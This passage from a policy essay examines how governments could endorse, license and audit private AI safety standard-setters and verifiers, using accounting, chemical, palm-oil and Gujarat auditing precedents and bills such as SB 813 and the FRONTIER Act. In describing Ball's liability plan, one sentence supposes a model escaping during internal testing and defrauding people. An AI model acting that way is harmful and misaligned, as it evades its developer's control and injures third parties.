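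Under section 108, the SEC may recognise the standards of a private body whose trustees serve the public interest. Most of the trustees must have had no association with an accounting firm for at least two years. The levy that the Act introduced must fund the body. The body must have procedures for dealing with new accounting problems promptly and by majority vote, and it must consider changes in business and the case for international convergence. The SEC must also find that the body can help it protect investors.

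In April 2003 the SEC (2003) found that FASB met these conditions. It recognised FASB's standards as "generally accepted", so companies must follow them in the accounts they file "unless the Commission directs otherwise". A new FASB standard therefore needs no vote by the SEC. The recognition still stands, and the SEC relied on it when it reviewed FASB's levy for 2025.

When the SEC recognised FASB, it said it expected FASB's parent foundation to tell it about planned appointments and consider its views. SEC staff can refer problems to FASB, which should deal with them in good time or explain why it cannot. The SEC said it would not dictate the outcome of FASB's projects and had rarely rejected a standard. It kept the power to write accounting rules itself, and the Act does not stop it from recognising a second body.

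The American method suits a fast-moving field because new standards take effect without a long official procedure. It also lets the government ask for a new or tougher standard, while the EU's procedure starts only after the IASB has finished. But the SEC has to notice a bad standard and act against it, whereas in the EU a bad standard has no effect until officials approve it. A supervisor short of staff or attention will tend to let standards through under the American method and delay them under the European one.

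Legislators using section 108 as a model for AI would have to change its test of independence. The test limits the influence of audit firms but does not mention executives of the companies whose accounts they audit. An AI law with the same wording would stop verifiers from dominating the board but leave developers free to do so. The Standards Authority that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic are planning would need trustees independent of all three companies before it made sense to recognise its standards in law.

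### Whether the standards helped where enforcement did not change

Many studies found that share trading became cheaper and easier when countries adopted the international accounting standards. Christensen, Hail and Leuz (2013), in *Mandatory IFRS Reporting and Changes in Enforcement*, examined whether the standards caused this. They measured liquidity, or how cheaply investors can trade a share, mainly by the gap between the prices at which people offer to buy and sell it. The gap tends to narrow when investors trust a company's accounts, because they worry less that the person they are trading with knows something they don't.

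Their main sample had 613,752 observations, each covering one company in one quarter between 2001 and 2009. It included up to 35 countries that adopted the standards and 21 that did not. Companies end their financial years at different times, so some reported under the new standards months before others. This let the researchers compare companies in the same quarter and group of countries, and filter out shocks that hit the whole group. They also asked securities regulators and partners at the accounting firm PwC when each country had substantially changed how it enforced accounting rules.

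Across all the adopting countries, the new standards had little effect on liquidity. The gains came from Finland, Germany, the Netherlands, Norway and the United Kingdom, which had all tightened enforcement at about the same time. For instance, they had begun selecting company accounts for examination, set up new agencies or strengthened penalties. Liquidity in these five countries rose by 18 to 23%. The researchers estimate that this saved the average company's investors between $350,000 and $1.5 million a year in trading costs.

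Christensen and colleagues tested whether those five countries gained because they had better institutions and so applied the standards properly. They looked at countries that had equally good institutions but had not changed their enforcement, including Australia, whose enforcement had long resembled Britain's, and mostly found no significant gain. They also looked at companies that had chosen the international standards years earlier, for which the new law changed little except the enforcement. Those companies' shares became easier to trade too, but only in the five countries. Japan tightened enforcement in 2005 without adopting the standards, and shares became easier to trade there as well.

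The study cannot show that the standards were useless. The five main countries adopted them and tightened enforcement at the same time, and good standards may make strict enforcement worthwhile. One of the researchers' additional models offers limited support for this, since on one of two measures tighter enforcement had a larger effect in countries that used the international standards. The researchers also had to judge which reforms counted as substantial, and other reforms may have accompanied them. But the results are hard to reconcile with the idea that adopting a good standard is enough. They also cast doubt on the Commission's 2015 review, which found higher liquidity among the improvements after ten years of the standards.

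The EU's 2002 regulation required member states to ensure compliance, but most made no substantial change at the time. A legislature that endorsed an AI testing standard without making anyone responsible for checking compliance would probably repeat that mistake. The mistake would also be harder to notice, because share prices reflect investors' trust every day, while a safety test that developers quietly ignore may look successful until something goes wrong.

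### Standards and the code of practice under the EU AI Act

One of the two ways the EU AI Act uses endorsement is through harmonised standards for "high-risk" AI systems, which are those in sensitive uses such as hiring or medical devices. The Commission asks CEN and CENELEC, two private associations of national standards bodies, to write a standard. If the standard meets the request, the Commission publishes a reference to it in the EU's *Official Journal*. A company that follows the standard then gets a presumption of conformity, which means authorities must assume that it meets the legal requirements the standard covers unless they can show otherwise. Companies may prove compliance in another way, but few want the expense and uncertainty.

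The standards have been slow to arrive. The Commission requested them in 2023 and wanted them by April 2025, but it announced the first only on 19 October 2026, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026). That standard, EN 18286:2026, covers quality management, the procedures a company uses to keep its systems within the rules. By then the EU had postponed the requirements for some high-risk systems to December 2027 and for those built into regulated products to August 2028. The private bodies' delay in producing the standards was one of the reasons.

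The drafting has also drawn criticism for its secrecy. In November 2026 the EU's ombudswoman, Teresa Anjinho, asked the Commission to develop the standards more transparently (European Ombudsman, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI*, 2026). Transparency matters more for these standards than for ordinary industrial ones, because a standard that carries a presumption of conformity largely determines what the law means in practice.

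The Act gives developers of the most capable general-purpose models four extra duties: to evaluate the models, assess and reduce risks, report incidents and maintain cybersecurity. *Toward a Federal Framework* (2026), a Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) comparison of frontier AI rules, notes that the Act words these duties broadly and leaves the detail to a voluntary code of practice.

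Independent experts chosen by the Commission's AI Office drafted that code, with comments from about a thousand participants, including developers, academics and campaign groups. The computer scientist Yoshua Bengio chaired the working group on technical risk mitigation. The code appeared on 10 July 2025, and on 1 August the Commission and a board of member-state representatives judged it an adequate way for developers to show compliance with the Act. Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral and OpenAI were among the companies that had signed by then. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security. Meta refused to sign, saying the code created legal uncertainty and went beyond the Act.

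Signatories can use the code to demonstrate compliance, but following it does not create a legal presumption that they comply, as following a harmonised standard would. The government also had much more influence over the text than it would over a harmonised standard, because it picked the drafters. Companies exert their influence later, since the code works largely through a safety and security framework that each developer writes for itself. For example, the European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that a developer must decide who oversees, owns, monitors and independently checks each serious risk, and must describe these roles in its own framework.

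The duties for general-purpose models took effect in August 2025, but the AI Office could enforce them only from 2 August 2026 (Xinhua, *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2*, 2026). Developers therefore had a year under the code when nobody could penalise them for breaking the underlying rules. If the accounting evidence is any guide, that year is weak evidence of what the code can achieve, and the AI Office's first investigations will be better evidence.

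### American state laws built on company frameworks

Several American states have gone further and built their laws around documents that the companies write. Leading developers had already published safety frameworks describing the dangers they test for and what they will do if a model proves dangerous. The new laws require companies to have and publish such a framework, but let them withhold sensitive details.

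California's governor signed S.B. 53 in September 2025, and it took effect in January 2026. It applies in full to developers with at least $500 million in annual revenue that have trained a model with more than 10^26 operations. A developer that breaks its own framework can face a penalty of up to $1 million per violation. New York's governor signed the similar RAISE Act in December 2025, and it applies from January 2027. By June 2026, Illinois had approved S.B. 315, and bills in Michigan and Massachusetts were at earlier stages.

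These laws let a state enforce a company's voluntary promises. Without them, a company that skipped a promised test would mainly risk embarrassment. But a developer can still rewrite its promises. California's law requires it to publish a significant change to its framework within 30 days and give its reasons, but it does not need anyone's permission. A single company can therefore loosen the law for itself, much as the industry body in the invented biological test could loosen it by changing a pass mark. The law would punish a company for breaking a commitment, but the company could avoid this by dropping the commitment first, as Anthropic did with a safety guarantee.

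The states also differ on who checks compliance. California and New York ask developers only to disclose whether they used an outside evaluator, while Illinois requires one. According to CSIS, legislators removed a similar requirement from drafts of both the California and New York laws. If a company can write its own rule and report on its own compliance, the state has endorsed very little.

### Whether endorsement freezes industry practice into law

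Critics worry that endorsement turns whatever companies already do into the legal standard and then keeps it there. The rule may be too weak from the start, or it may become outdated later, and these two problems have different remedies.

Automatic updating can keep a rule current. FASB's standards have changed constantly since 1973 without a new act of Congress each time, and a developer can revise its safety framework whenever it learns something new. But updating doesn't fix a rule that was too weak to begin with, and it can weaken the rule further if the people who write the updates want that.

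The critics have considerable evidence for the second problem. CSIS found that the most demanding state bills failed, while more modest ones that mirrored what companies already did became law. California's S.B. 1047 would have required developers to be able to shut down their models completely. The governor vetoed it in 2024, and none of the newer bills in California, New York, Illinois or Michigan contains that requirement. CSIS also cites an Oxford comparison that found that the companies' published frameworks align closely with the safety measures in the EU code. CSIS describes the most widely accepted measures as a minimum that everyone involved could agree on.

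That agreement need not mean that companies dictated the rules. CSIS argues that rules and company practice developed together, with many of the same experts and companies taking part in Europe and the United States. Some rules also went further than the industry wanted. For example, the EU code requires outside evaluation of the most capable models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or the developer cannot find qualified evaluators. Companies had complained that this requirement went beyond the Act, but the code kept a softened version.

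Writing existing practice into law can also achieve more than critics suggest, because practice varies. CSIS cites a 2025 index by the Future of Life Institute, a nonprofit that campaigns on AI risk, which found that only three of seven companies reported substantial testing for dangerous capabilities. A law requiring all seven to do what the best three did would in a sense freeze industry practice, but it would still be an improvement, and it would make it harder for those three to cut back under competitive pressure. The laws passed so far do less, because they mostly require each company to have a process and let the company decide what it contains.

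OpenAI's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) calls the California, New York and Illinois laws a foundation for federal legislation, "not its endpoint", although it also proposes that the federal law displace state rules on the same risks. The plan would add compulsory testing by CAISI and yearly outside audits, which would give the government much better information. But CAISI could only recommend changes, and the most important decision, whether to release the model, would stay with the developer.

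The objection is therefore strongest against endorsements that officials can accept or trim but not strengthen, and that last until someone acts to end them. The EU's procedure for accounting standards has the first weakness, and its hedging omission shows the second. The SEC's practice of referring problems to FASB partly addresses the first, and an expiry date would address the second. For AI tests, a term of about a year might be right, since the private body would then have to produce a better test to keep its legal status, and officials would have a regular occasion to demand one. The law would also need a fallback, such as a test written by CAISI, in case the endorsement expired before the new test was ready.

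## Getting developers to join through legal protection, public contracts or compulsion

A voluntary safety body can check only the developers that agree to deal with it. Joining takes staff time, requires sharing confidential information and may delay a release, while some of the benefits also reach companies that stay out. Nash points out that a firm can gain from a trade association's lobbying without being a member. Similarly, careless AI companies benefit if a safety body persuades the public that the industry is careful.

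Members also get a badge, which is more useful to some companies than to others. A company with a good record may not need one and may not want to share its reputation with weaker rivals, while a company with a poor record can use the badge to look like everyone else. Unless the body can identify and expel companies with poor records, it may attract those it should least want to vouch for, a problem economists call adverse selection. *The prospects for industry self-regulation of environmental externalities* (Lenox, 2004) discusses this problem alongside free riding and moral hazard, which here means slacking after getting the badge.

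### Who joined the chemical industry's programme

The best-known test of this worry comes from the American chemical industry. In 1984 a leak at a Union Carbide plant in Bhopal, India, killed thousands of people. Over the 1980s the share of Americans with a favourable view of the industry fell from 30% to 14%. In October 1989 its main trade association launched Responsible Care, a programme that every member had to adopt. Its six codes contained more than 100 management practices but set no targets. For example, a company had to keep reducing its waste but could decide by how much. Companies graded their own progress each year, with no outside check required, and the association had never expelled a member for falling short.

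King and Lenox, in *Industry Self-Regulation Without Sanctions* (2000), studied 3,606 plants belonging to about 1,500 firms between 1987 and 1996. They weighted each plant's reported releases of 246 chemicals by toxicity and compared the total with that expected for a plant of its size and industry. In 1990 only 130 of the firms were members, but they owned about a third of the plants.

Members tended to be large, well known and focused on chemicals, so they had the most to lose from the industry's bad name. They were also dirtier than other firms in the same line of business, and each year they improved by 0.045 standard deviations less than non-members, measured against the spread of emissions among comparable plants. That gap was no longer statistically significant when King and Lenox compared each firm only with itself over time, although this stricter test relied only on firms that joined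 or left after 1990. The study is therefore good evidence that Responsible Care did not make its members improve faster, but only weak evidence that it slowed them down.

The evidence that dirty firms joined for protection is also weaker than it looks. Most early members already belonged to the trade association when it adopted the programme, so they had not chosen to take part. Firms that joined between 1991 and 1996 were also dirtier than non-members, which fits the explanation better, but so were the firms that left. Members may also have looked dirtier because they reported their emissions more fully.

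Encouragingly, non-members' emissions began to fall about 11 percentage points a year faster after 1990, while members' rate of decline hardly changed. King and Lenox suggest that the programme may have drawn public attention to the firms outside it. The Duke Chronicle's *Fuqua study finds pollution problems* (2002) reports that the industry later tightened the programme by replacing the old codes and adding a compulsory security programme with outside verification.

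### Who joined the palm oil scheme

Stricter rules can produce the opposite problem. The Roundtable on Sustainable Palm Oil sends outside auditors to plantations and restricts the clearing of valuable forest. *Effect of oil palm sustainability certification on deforestation and fire in Indonesia* (Carlson and colleagues, 2018) combined satellite records of tree loss and fire from 2001 to 2015 with maps of certified and uncertified plantations covering about 188,000 square kilometres. It estimated that certification reduced forest loss on certified plantations by a third, to 6.6% a year from the 9.8% expected without it. Certification had no detectable effect on fires or on forest loss in peatlands, which store large amounts of carbon.

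The reduction saved little forest in total, because most plantations had little left when they were certified. By 2015 certified plantations held less than 1% of the forest remaining on Indonesian oil palm plantations. Cutting the annual loss by 3.2 percentage points on 1% of the forest saves about 32 of every 100,000 hectares a year. Growers who had already cleared their land could accept a ban on clearing and lose almost nothing, while those with forest still to clear had good reason not to get certified.

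Responsible Care required little and admitted firms with poor records, whereas the palm oil scheme required more and attracted growers with little to change. If an AI safety body's biological tests were easy, a careless developer could pass them and advertise the result, but demanding tests might mostly attract developers that had already built the safeguards. A government that wants developers without those safeguards to join has to make membership worth more to them or make it compulsory.

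### Legal protection for certified developers

Governments can reward developers who join a safety body by protecting them from lawsuits. Someone injured by a product can usually sue a company that failed to take reasonable care, but AI developers do not yet know how courts will apply this rule when a customer misuses a model to hurt a third person. *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (Ball, 2025) proposes giving developers certainty about such cases if they submit to private oversight.

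Under Ball's plan, a government commission licenses several private bodies, which write safety and security standards. A developer may choose one of these bodies, which will certify it if it meets the standards. The body then audits the developer every year. While certified, the developer has a safe harbour from lawsuits over injury or damage that other people cause by misusing its models. It remains liable for breaches of civil rights or consumer protection statutes and for harm from its own use of a model, for example if the model escapes during internal testing and defrauds people. The developer loses the protection if it is reckless, deceitful or grossly negligent, or if the private body withdraws its certificate.

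Ball argues that a telephone company does not pay for frauds committed by phone, and that AI will be just as basic a technology. But AI developers can do more than a telephone company to prevent misuse, for example by training a model to refuse dangerous requests, and the threat of lawsuits gives them a reason to do it. The safe harbour would also appeal most to developers whose models are easiest to misuse, and a certifier should examine those developers most sceptically. Ball's yearly audits would help, as would one of Ball's suggested variations, in which full protection stops at a set level of harm, such as $500 million in property damage.

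California came close to trying the idea with SB 813, a bill sponsored by Fathom, an organisation where Ball was a fellow and which hoped to become a certifier. Under the March 2025 version, analysed in the California Senate Judiciary Committee's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2025), the state's attorney general would have designated private certifiers for three years at a time. A model's certification would have given defendants a complete defence against claims for injury or property damage, unless they had acted intentionally. The attorney general could have dismissed a certifier that ignored its own plan, lost its independence or certified a model that then caused significant harm, but could not have changed a certifier's plan.

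The defence covered companies that used a certified model as well as those that built it. The committee's staff gave the example of a firm that notices serious faults in certified self-driving software, puts its cars on the road anyway and kills a pedestrian. The victim's family could not have sued either the firm or the developer. The staff also expected certifiers to lower their standards to win clients. Child safety advocates and consumer lawyers opposed the bill. Despite the near-immunity it offered companies, the bill also drew opposition from the California Chamber of Commerce and the trade association TechNet, which complained that it gave industry too little say in the certifying bodies.

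Senator Jerry McNerney, who wrote the bill, agreed to weaken the protection. Under the new version, courts would presume that the developer of a certified model had taken reasonable care, but an injured person could present evidence that it had not. Later drafts dropped this presumption, as the digests in CalMatters' *SB 813* (2026) show, and proposed a state commission on AI standards instead. In August 2026 legislators removed the commission too, a change that BSA, a software trade association, welcomed.

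Governor Gavin Newsom signed what was left of the bill on 9 September. The law, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 813* (2026), requires a state agency to set up a way of designating independent verification organisations by January 2028, but developers do not have to use them. If someone sues a developer, the fact that it had an audit is "relevant to, but not conclusive of" the case. This gives developers almost no new legal reason to hire a verifier, since courts could already consider whether a company followed good safety standards, as the consumer lawyers had pointed out.

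### Public contracts as a reward

A government can also reward certified companies by buying from them, which may not need a new law. European governments did this with timber. In 2000 the British government committed to seeking legal and sustainable wood for its own use, but its purchasing officials could not inspect the forests themselves, so it turned to private certificates. European procurement law did not let the government insist on one private label, so it wrote its own criteria, had specialists compare the main certification schemes with them, and told departments which certificates to accept. Suppliers could offer other evidence, but someone had to check it case by case, so a certificate was usually easier.

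This gave the government influence over schemes it did not run. In its first assessment, in 2004, the government accepted the Forest Stewardship Council's certificates as proof that timber was sustainable. It accepted certificates from the Programme for the Endorsement of Forest Certification, a rival founded by forest owners, only as proof that timber was legal. The rival changed its rules, and the government upgraded it the following year. But the assessment dealt mainly with the schemes' rules and procedures, so the upgrade is weaker evidence of change in the forests.

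AI procurement could work in the same way. A government would publish what it expects from a safety certificate, assess the private certifiers and buy only from developers that hold an accepted certificate. The United States already does something similar for cloud computing through FedRAMP, a programme in which accredited private assessors test the security of services that federal agencies want to use. The California Senate Judiciary Committee's staff suggested that the trust of procurement officers and other customers might be enough incentive for developers to seek certification, even without legal immunity.

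Refusing to buy is harder with AI than with timber. An official who rejects one supplier's planks can buy nearly identical ones elsewhere, but only a few companies make the most capable models. A defence agency that wanted a particular model would press for an exemption, and each exemption would make the rule less credible. Government sales may also matter little to a developer that earns most of its money from businesses and the public. It could certify only the version it sells to the government, unless the rule covered all its models. Procurement therefore looks more useful for getting certification started, especially if banks and hospitals copy the government's requirements, than for bringing in a developer determined to stay out.

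### Compulsory membership

The United States first rewarded brokers for joining self-regulatory associations and later compelled them to join. In 1938 Congress allowed brokers to form these associations under the SEC but did not make anyone join. Members could give each other discounts that they denied to outsiders, which made staying out expensive. Some brokers stayed out anyway, and in 1964 Congress had the SEC regulate them directly. Because membership was still voluntary, the government had to run a second inspection service for non-members until 1983, when Congress ended direct regulation and made membership compulsory.

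American power companies created a national reliability council in 1968, three years after a huge blackout in the north-east, and for decades its standards were voluntary. In August 2003 another blackout cut power to about 50 million people in the United States and Canada. The official inquiry found that companies had violated the standards and recommended making them compulsory. Congress did so in 2005, and the first standards became enforceable in 2007. Power companies still don't have to join the council's successor, the North American Electric Reliability Corporation, but they must obey its standards and can be fined if they don't.

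The electricity model would suit AI better than strictly compulsory membership. A developer such as Cohere would have to pass the same tests as its rivals, but would not have to join an association they dominate. It would therefore need a way to comment on the rules and to appeal to a public agency. Compulsion would bring in every developer but would not improve the rules, and requiring everyone to take a weak test could be worse than having half the industry take a demanding one.

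Some developers now want testing to be compulsory. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 813 (McNerney)* (2026) quotes a June essay by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, calling for mandatory outside testing of powerful models for cyber, biological and loss-of-control risks, and for automated research that could accelerate those risks. Under his proposal, developers could not release models that failed to meet high safety standards. A developer that already pays for such tests has a commercial reason to want its rivals to pay too, though the proposal may still be sound.

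Foreign developers are harder to compel, but a government could put pressure on them through their customers. Hadfield (2026), in *Legal Infrastructure for Transformative AI Governance*, proposes a national register of advanced models, with penalties for businesses that buy access to an unregistered one. Employers face similar penalties if they fail to check that a worker may legally work in the country. A government could also penalize businesses that buy access to models that have not passed the required tests. This would affect a foreign company that sells to American businesses, but not someone who downloads a free model for private use.

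### Making private regulators compete

Compulsion usually leaves an industry with a single private regulator, which a government may find impossible to replace. *Regulatory Markets for AI Safety* (Clark and Hadfield, 2020) proposes that the government decide what result it wants and license several private regulators to achieve it. Every developer would have to hire one of them and follow its rules, but could choose which one. Jack Clark worked at OpenAI when the paper came out and later co-founded Anthropic.

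In Hadfield's example, the government might require that an AI model make it no easier for a terrorist group to build a biological weapon than existing tools do. Each private regulator would devise its own tests for this and apply them to its clients. The regulators would compete on price and on the quality of their methods, which should attract investment into a field that badly needs better methods. Ball's plan draws heavily on this proposal but makes participation optional.

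Developers might choose the most lenient regulator, as they might with the Cato Institute's competing evaluators. Hadfield answers that a regulator's market share "drops to zero" if the government finds that it has failed. This threat is credible when other regulators can take over its clients. Ball would also penalise the clients: if a lenient regulator loses its licence after one developer's model causes a disaster, every developer it certified loses its legal protection. Developers therefore have a reason to avoid a regulator known to be lenient.

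Both answers are weaker in an industry this small. If three regulators shared six developers, each would have about two clients, and losing one could cost it half its income. A developer could threaten to leave in order to bargain over the tests. Ball's penalty would also punish careful companies for a rival's disaster, and a government might hesitate to strip several leading developers of protection at once. Clark and Hadfield themselves discuss two discouraging precedents. Credit rating agencies were paid by the sellers of securities, who could choose between them, and gave high ratings to many of the mortgage investments that failed in the 2008 financial crisis. The Boeing 737 MAX crashed twice after the American aviation regulator had left much of the safety checking to Boeing. Clark and Hadfield find more hopeful lessons in the private certification of medical devices and in Britain's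 approved regulators for lawyers.

How the government rewards private regulators may matter more than how many there are. *Both Eyes Open* (Bova, Di Stefano and Han, 2023) studies this with an evolutionary game, a model in which players gradually copy the most successful strategies. Developers can be careful or cut corners to get ahead, and regulators can spend money on thorough checks or skip them. The paper compares bounty incentives, which pay regulators only when they catch unsafe behaviour, with vigilant incentives, which pay them unless the government finds that they missed something.

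Bounties that governments pay regulators for catching misbehaving developers tend to fail once developers adjust to the regulator they have. Suppose, with invented figures, that thorough checks cost a regulator $2 million and the bounty is $10 million. Developers behave well under a thorough regulator, so it catches nothing, earns no bounty and loses its $2 million. They behave badly under a lax regulator, which also catches nothing but spends nothing. Over time, regulators therefore become lax.

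With vigilant incentives, the thorough regulator keeps $8 million of its reward. The lax one collects $10 million unless the government finds out what it missed. Being thorough is therefore more profitable on average if the government finds out more than one time in five. The lax regulator earns an average of $5 million if the government finds out half the time, and $9 million if it finds out one time in ten.

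That point changes if developers can shop for an easy regulator. If being lax also brought a regulator $4 million of extra business, and a regulator that was caught lost everything, the government would have to discover about 43% of failures to make it worthwhile for regulators to be thorough. The game doesn't show that a real government could do this, and it would be difficult with AI, because a model that could help build a weapon may cause no visible harm for years. The government would have to look for failures before they did any damage. For example, CAISI could retest a random sample of the models that private regulators had passed.

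## Licensing and auditing the private verifiers

A government needs to retest a private verifier's work mainly because developers usually choose and pay the verifier, which gives it a reason to be lenient. Financial auditors have the same conflict of interest, and governments have tried to manage it by changing who picks and pays them, licensing them and checking samples of their work. The clearest evidence that such changes can help comes from factories in western India.

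### Pollution auditors in Gujarat

The state of Gujarat requires many of its factories to hire an outside auditor, who measures their pollution and reports to the state regulator. *Truth-telling by Third-party Auditors and the Response of Polluting Firms* (Duflo, Greenstone and colleagues, 2013) describes a two-year experiment there with 473 plants. Until then each plant had picked its own auditor and negotiated the fee, which was often too low to pay for proper measurements.

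The researchers changed the rules for about half the plants, selected at random, and kept the old system for the rest. Under the new rules, they assigned auditors randomly, so a plant could not choose a lenient one. A central fund paid the auditors a fixed fee, well above the usual rate. Technicians then repeated the measurements at a random sample of plants. In the second year, auditors whose readings came closest to the technicians' earned more.

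Under the old system, auditors reported that 7% of plants exceeded the legal limit for particulate matter, a harmful air pollutant. The true figure was 59%, according to Duflo and colleagues, so auditors wrongly passed at least 52 of every 100 plants. Many of the false readings were just below the limit. Under the new rules, auditors were about 80% less likely to falsely report that a plant complied. The plants also cut their pollution by about 0.2 standard deviations on average, mostly because the worst polluters reduced their emissions.

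Auditors who worked under both systems at the same time reported more honestly under the new one. This suggests that the old system failed because of its incentives rather than because the auditors were incapable. The experiment cannot separate the effects of random assignment, better pay and repeat measurements, because it introduced them together. It also helped that the regulator could already shut down the worst polluters, so an honest report had consequences.

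AI would be harder to audit, because nobody can measure a model's dangerous capabilities as reliably as a technician can measure smoke from a chimney. Gujarat also had enough auditors to make random assignment meaningful, while only a handful of organisations can test the most capable AI models.

### Licensed verifiers in the FRONTIER Act

The most detailed American plan for licensing AI verifiers is the *FRONTIER Act* (2026), a U.S. House bill that Republican Jay Obernolte and Democrat Lori Trahan introduced in July with four colleagues. In September, the legislation tracker LegiScan listed the bill as pending before the House Energy and Commerce Committee (*US HB9925*).

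The bill has two kinds of audit. A "large" frontier developer, with revenue above $50 million and at least $1 billion of AI spending over three years, must hire an outside auditor every year to check whether it followed its own safety framework. This auditor needs no licence. Neither the developer nor the auditor may have a financial interest in the other, and the auditor's fee must not depend on the result.

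A "very large" developer, with revenue above $5 billion and at least $10 billion of AI spending over three years, must also retain a licensed independent verification organization (IVO). The IVO has the harder job of deciding whether the developer's framework and safeguards are good enough. Its work covers both released models and those the developer uses only internally.

To get a licence, an applicant submits a plan to a new Under Secretary of Commerce for AI Security. The plan sets out the tests and methods the applicant would use, how it would keep them up to date, how it would propose and check corrections, and how well qualified its staff and subcontractors are. Before granting a licence, the Under Secretary must find that the applicant is independent of the AI industry and that every element of its plan is adequate.

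The IVO can then demand unredacted records, access to systems and interviews with staff. The developer may impose only narrow security rules that protect trade secrets and confidential business information. If the developer withholds anything, the IVO must describe the limitation in its report. A developer that refuses access faces a penalty of up to $1 million for each day of the violation.

IVOs must send reports to the Under Secretary and the developer at the same time, at least every six months. If an IVO reports that a company's safeguards against biological misuse are too weak, for example, the company has 14 days to say what it will do, and the IVO then has seven days to judge whether that is enough. Within 30 days of receiving the report, the company must file its response with the government and publish a redacted copy of the report. If the IVO believes a catastrophe is imminent,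 it must tell the Secretary of Commerce within 72 hours, who can issue an emergency order.

Under the FRONTIER Act, the government and the developer receive the auditor's report at the same time, which makes it harder for the developer to bargain over the wording. The developer then has time to respond to any mistakes. Google's plan would let a company respond before the auditor finalised its findings, which helps to correct factual mistakes but also gives the company a chance to soften the conclusions.

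The Under Secretary must revoke an IVO's licence on any of several grounds, including a misleading plan, failure to follow the plan, loss of independence and obsolete methods. The most ambitious ground is that models the IVO verified turned out to be inadequately safe. This ground does not apply if the IVO had identified the problem and recommended an adequate correction that the developer failed to make.

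That exception gives IVOs a good reason to report problems. It may also encourage them to list every weakness they can think of, which would make the serious ones harder for officials to spot. The threat works only if somebody discovers that a verified model was unsafe. The Under Secretary may order an extra assessment to reproduce an IVO's findings, but the bill does not require regular or random re-checking like Gujarat's.

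The standard is also unusually hard to apply. An IVO must judge whether a model's anticipated benefits outweigh its catastrophic risk, given the likelihood and size of both. If a model has a 1 in 1,000 chance of contributing to an attack that kills 1,000 people, the expected toll is one death. Whether the model should pass then depends on how much good it will do. A safety laboratory knows very little about that, while the developer's sales staff will make many claims about it. Two competent IVOs could therefore reach opposite conclusions from the same test results.

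Supporters of the bill expect competition among verifiers to improve testing methods. The Office of Congresswoman Lori Trahan's *Trahan-Obernolte AI Framework FAQ* (2026) calls private verifiers "inherently more agile than a federal regulator". Fathom, which has hoped to become a certifier itself, praises the bill for licensing competing organisations rather than writing a single testing method into the statute. Competition could reasonably be expected to improve the tests, but because the July version lets each developer choose its own IVO, IVOs would also compete to please developers.

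The FRONTIER Act does little to establish the government office that would supervise this market. *The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office*, a LessWrong post, points out that the bill creates the position of Under Secretary in a single line of its definitions. That official would have 180 days to write rules on licensing, conflicts of interest and minimum standards for assessments. The bill charges large developers a registration fee, but sets it to cover the cost of the register, not the cost of supervising IVOs.

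An understaffed office might approve weak applicants or approve nobody. If it approved nobody, the system would not start, because very large developers need not hire an IVO until a year after the Under Secretary licenses the first one with room for clients. The bill does ask the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, to report every year on how many IVOs there are, whether they can meet demand and how independent they are.

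Employees can also reveal whether a developer has misled its verifier. DLA Piper's *Unpacking the Great American AI Act* (2026), a law firm's analysis of a broader June draft, describes protection for staff and contractors who report AI violations. Americans for Responsible Innovation (ARI), an advocacy group that favours stronger AI regulation, complained that the FRONTIER Act gave whistleblowers no way to report violations. The bill lets any member of the public report a serious safety incident in confidence, but an engineer who saw a manager hide test results from an IVO would not necessarily have an incident to report.

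### Changes to the bill and rival plans

OpenAI backed parts of the bill on 15 September. CBS News' *OpenAI backs measure that would require independent audits of AI models* (2026) reports that the company had not previously supported a federal requirement for outside assessment. Trahan released a summary of an updated version on 19 November, with the full text to follow, according to Targeted News Service. One of her revisions would have the government assign evaluators.

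This brings the bill closer to the Gujarat experiment. A developer that cannot choose its evaluator cannot reward a lenient one with repeat business. Assignment would be less useful if the developer could still negotiate the fee, or if there were only two or three evaluators, since the developer would soon learn what to expect from each.

Anthropic preferred a lighter approach. In October, Politico published a confidential bill that the company had been circulating in Congress, under which evaluators would need no licence. New organisations could then start work at once, without waiting for the government to set up a licensing office. But the government could not discipline a careless evaluator by revoking its licence. Developers would have little reason to dismiss an evaluator for being too lenient, so someone else would need the power to do so.

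ARI's *Responsible Innovation at the Frontier* instead proposes that the government examine developers first. It distinguishes compliance, meaning whether a developer follows its framework, from adequacy, meaning whether the framework meets federal standards. Private verifiers could eventually help with compliance, but only the government would judge adequacy. The FRONTIER Act has private IVOs judge adequacy, the more political of the two judgments.

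Under ARI's plan, federal examiners would at first examine every covered developer. Once there were enough competent private verifiers for a type of risk, each developer would face two examinations for that risk, one by the government and one by a verifier of its choice. Later, a second private verifier, assigned by the government, could replace the government examiner. Any marked difference between the two results would draw scrutiny, and the government would always conduct some examinations itself.

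Fees would go through a fund that the regulator runs. The plan would also limit how much of a verifier's income can come from one developer, rotate examiners and restrict their moves to companies they have examined. Developers would get no legal protection for passing an examination. Verifiers might get limited protection while the government was examining the same risk, but would lose it once the public depended mainly on their work. By contrast, the July FRONTIER Act protects licensed verifiers from almost all lawsuits over catastrophes, except where a victim can prove wilful misconduct.

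IVOs need some protection, because one successful lawsuit over a disaster could bankrupt a small testing firm, and fear of one could keep others out of the business. But immunity removes a reason to be careful and leaves losing the licence as nearly the only penalty for incompetence. ARI's approach seems better, provided insurers are willing to cover verifiers by the time the protection ends.

ARI's plan deals with the conflict of interest more thoroughly than the July bill, but it needs a lot of people. It covers five types of risk, so with six developers and two examinations for each risk, examiners would need to complete 60 examinations per cycle. The limit on income from one client would also be hard to meet at first, since a verifier with two clients paying the same amount would break any limit below 50%. ARI says the limit should reflect the size of the market, and its plan can operate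 without private verifiers if the market never develops.

The plan depends instead on the government's ability to hire. ARI thinks the government can maintain deep expertise but will probably run short of capacity as the number of developers and models grows. Thomas's doubts about public pay apply here too, though ARI suggests using the special hiring and pay powers of a national laboratory.

### How the EU approved biofuel certifiers

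The European Union has tried licensing private certifiers based on their plans. The sustainability criteria in its 2009 renewable energy law barred biofuel crops from land that had recently been primary forest or peatland, for instance, and required the fuel to emit less greenhouse gas than petrol or diesel. Private certification schemes could apply to the European Commission for recognition, which lasted up to five years. The Commission compared a scheme's rules with the legal criteria, and once it recognised the scheme, every member state had to accept its certificates.

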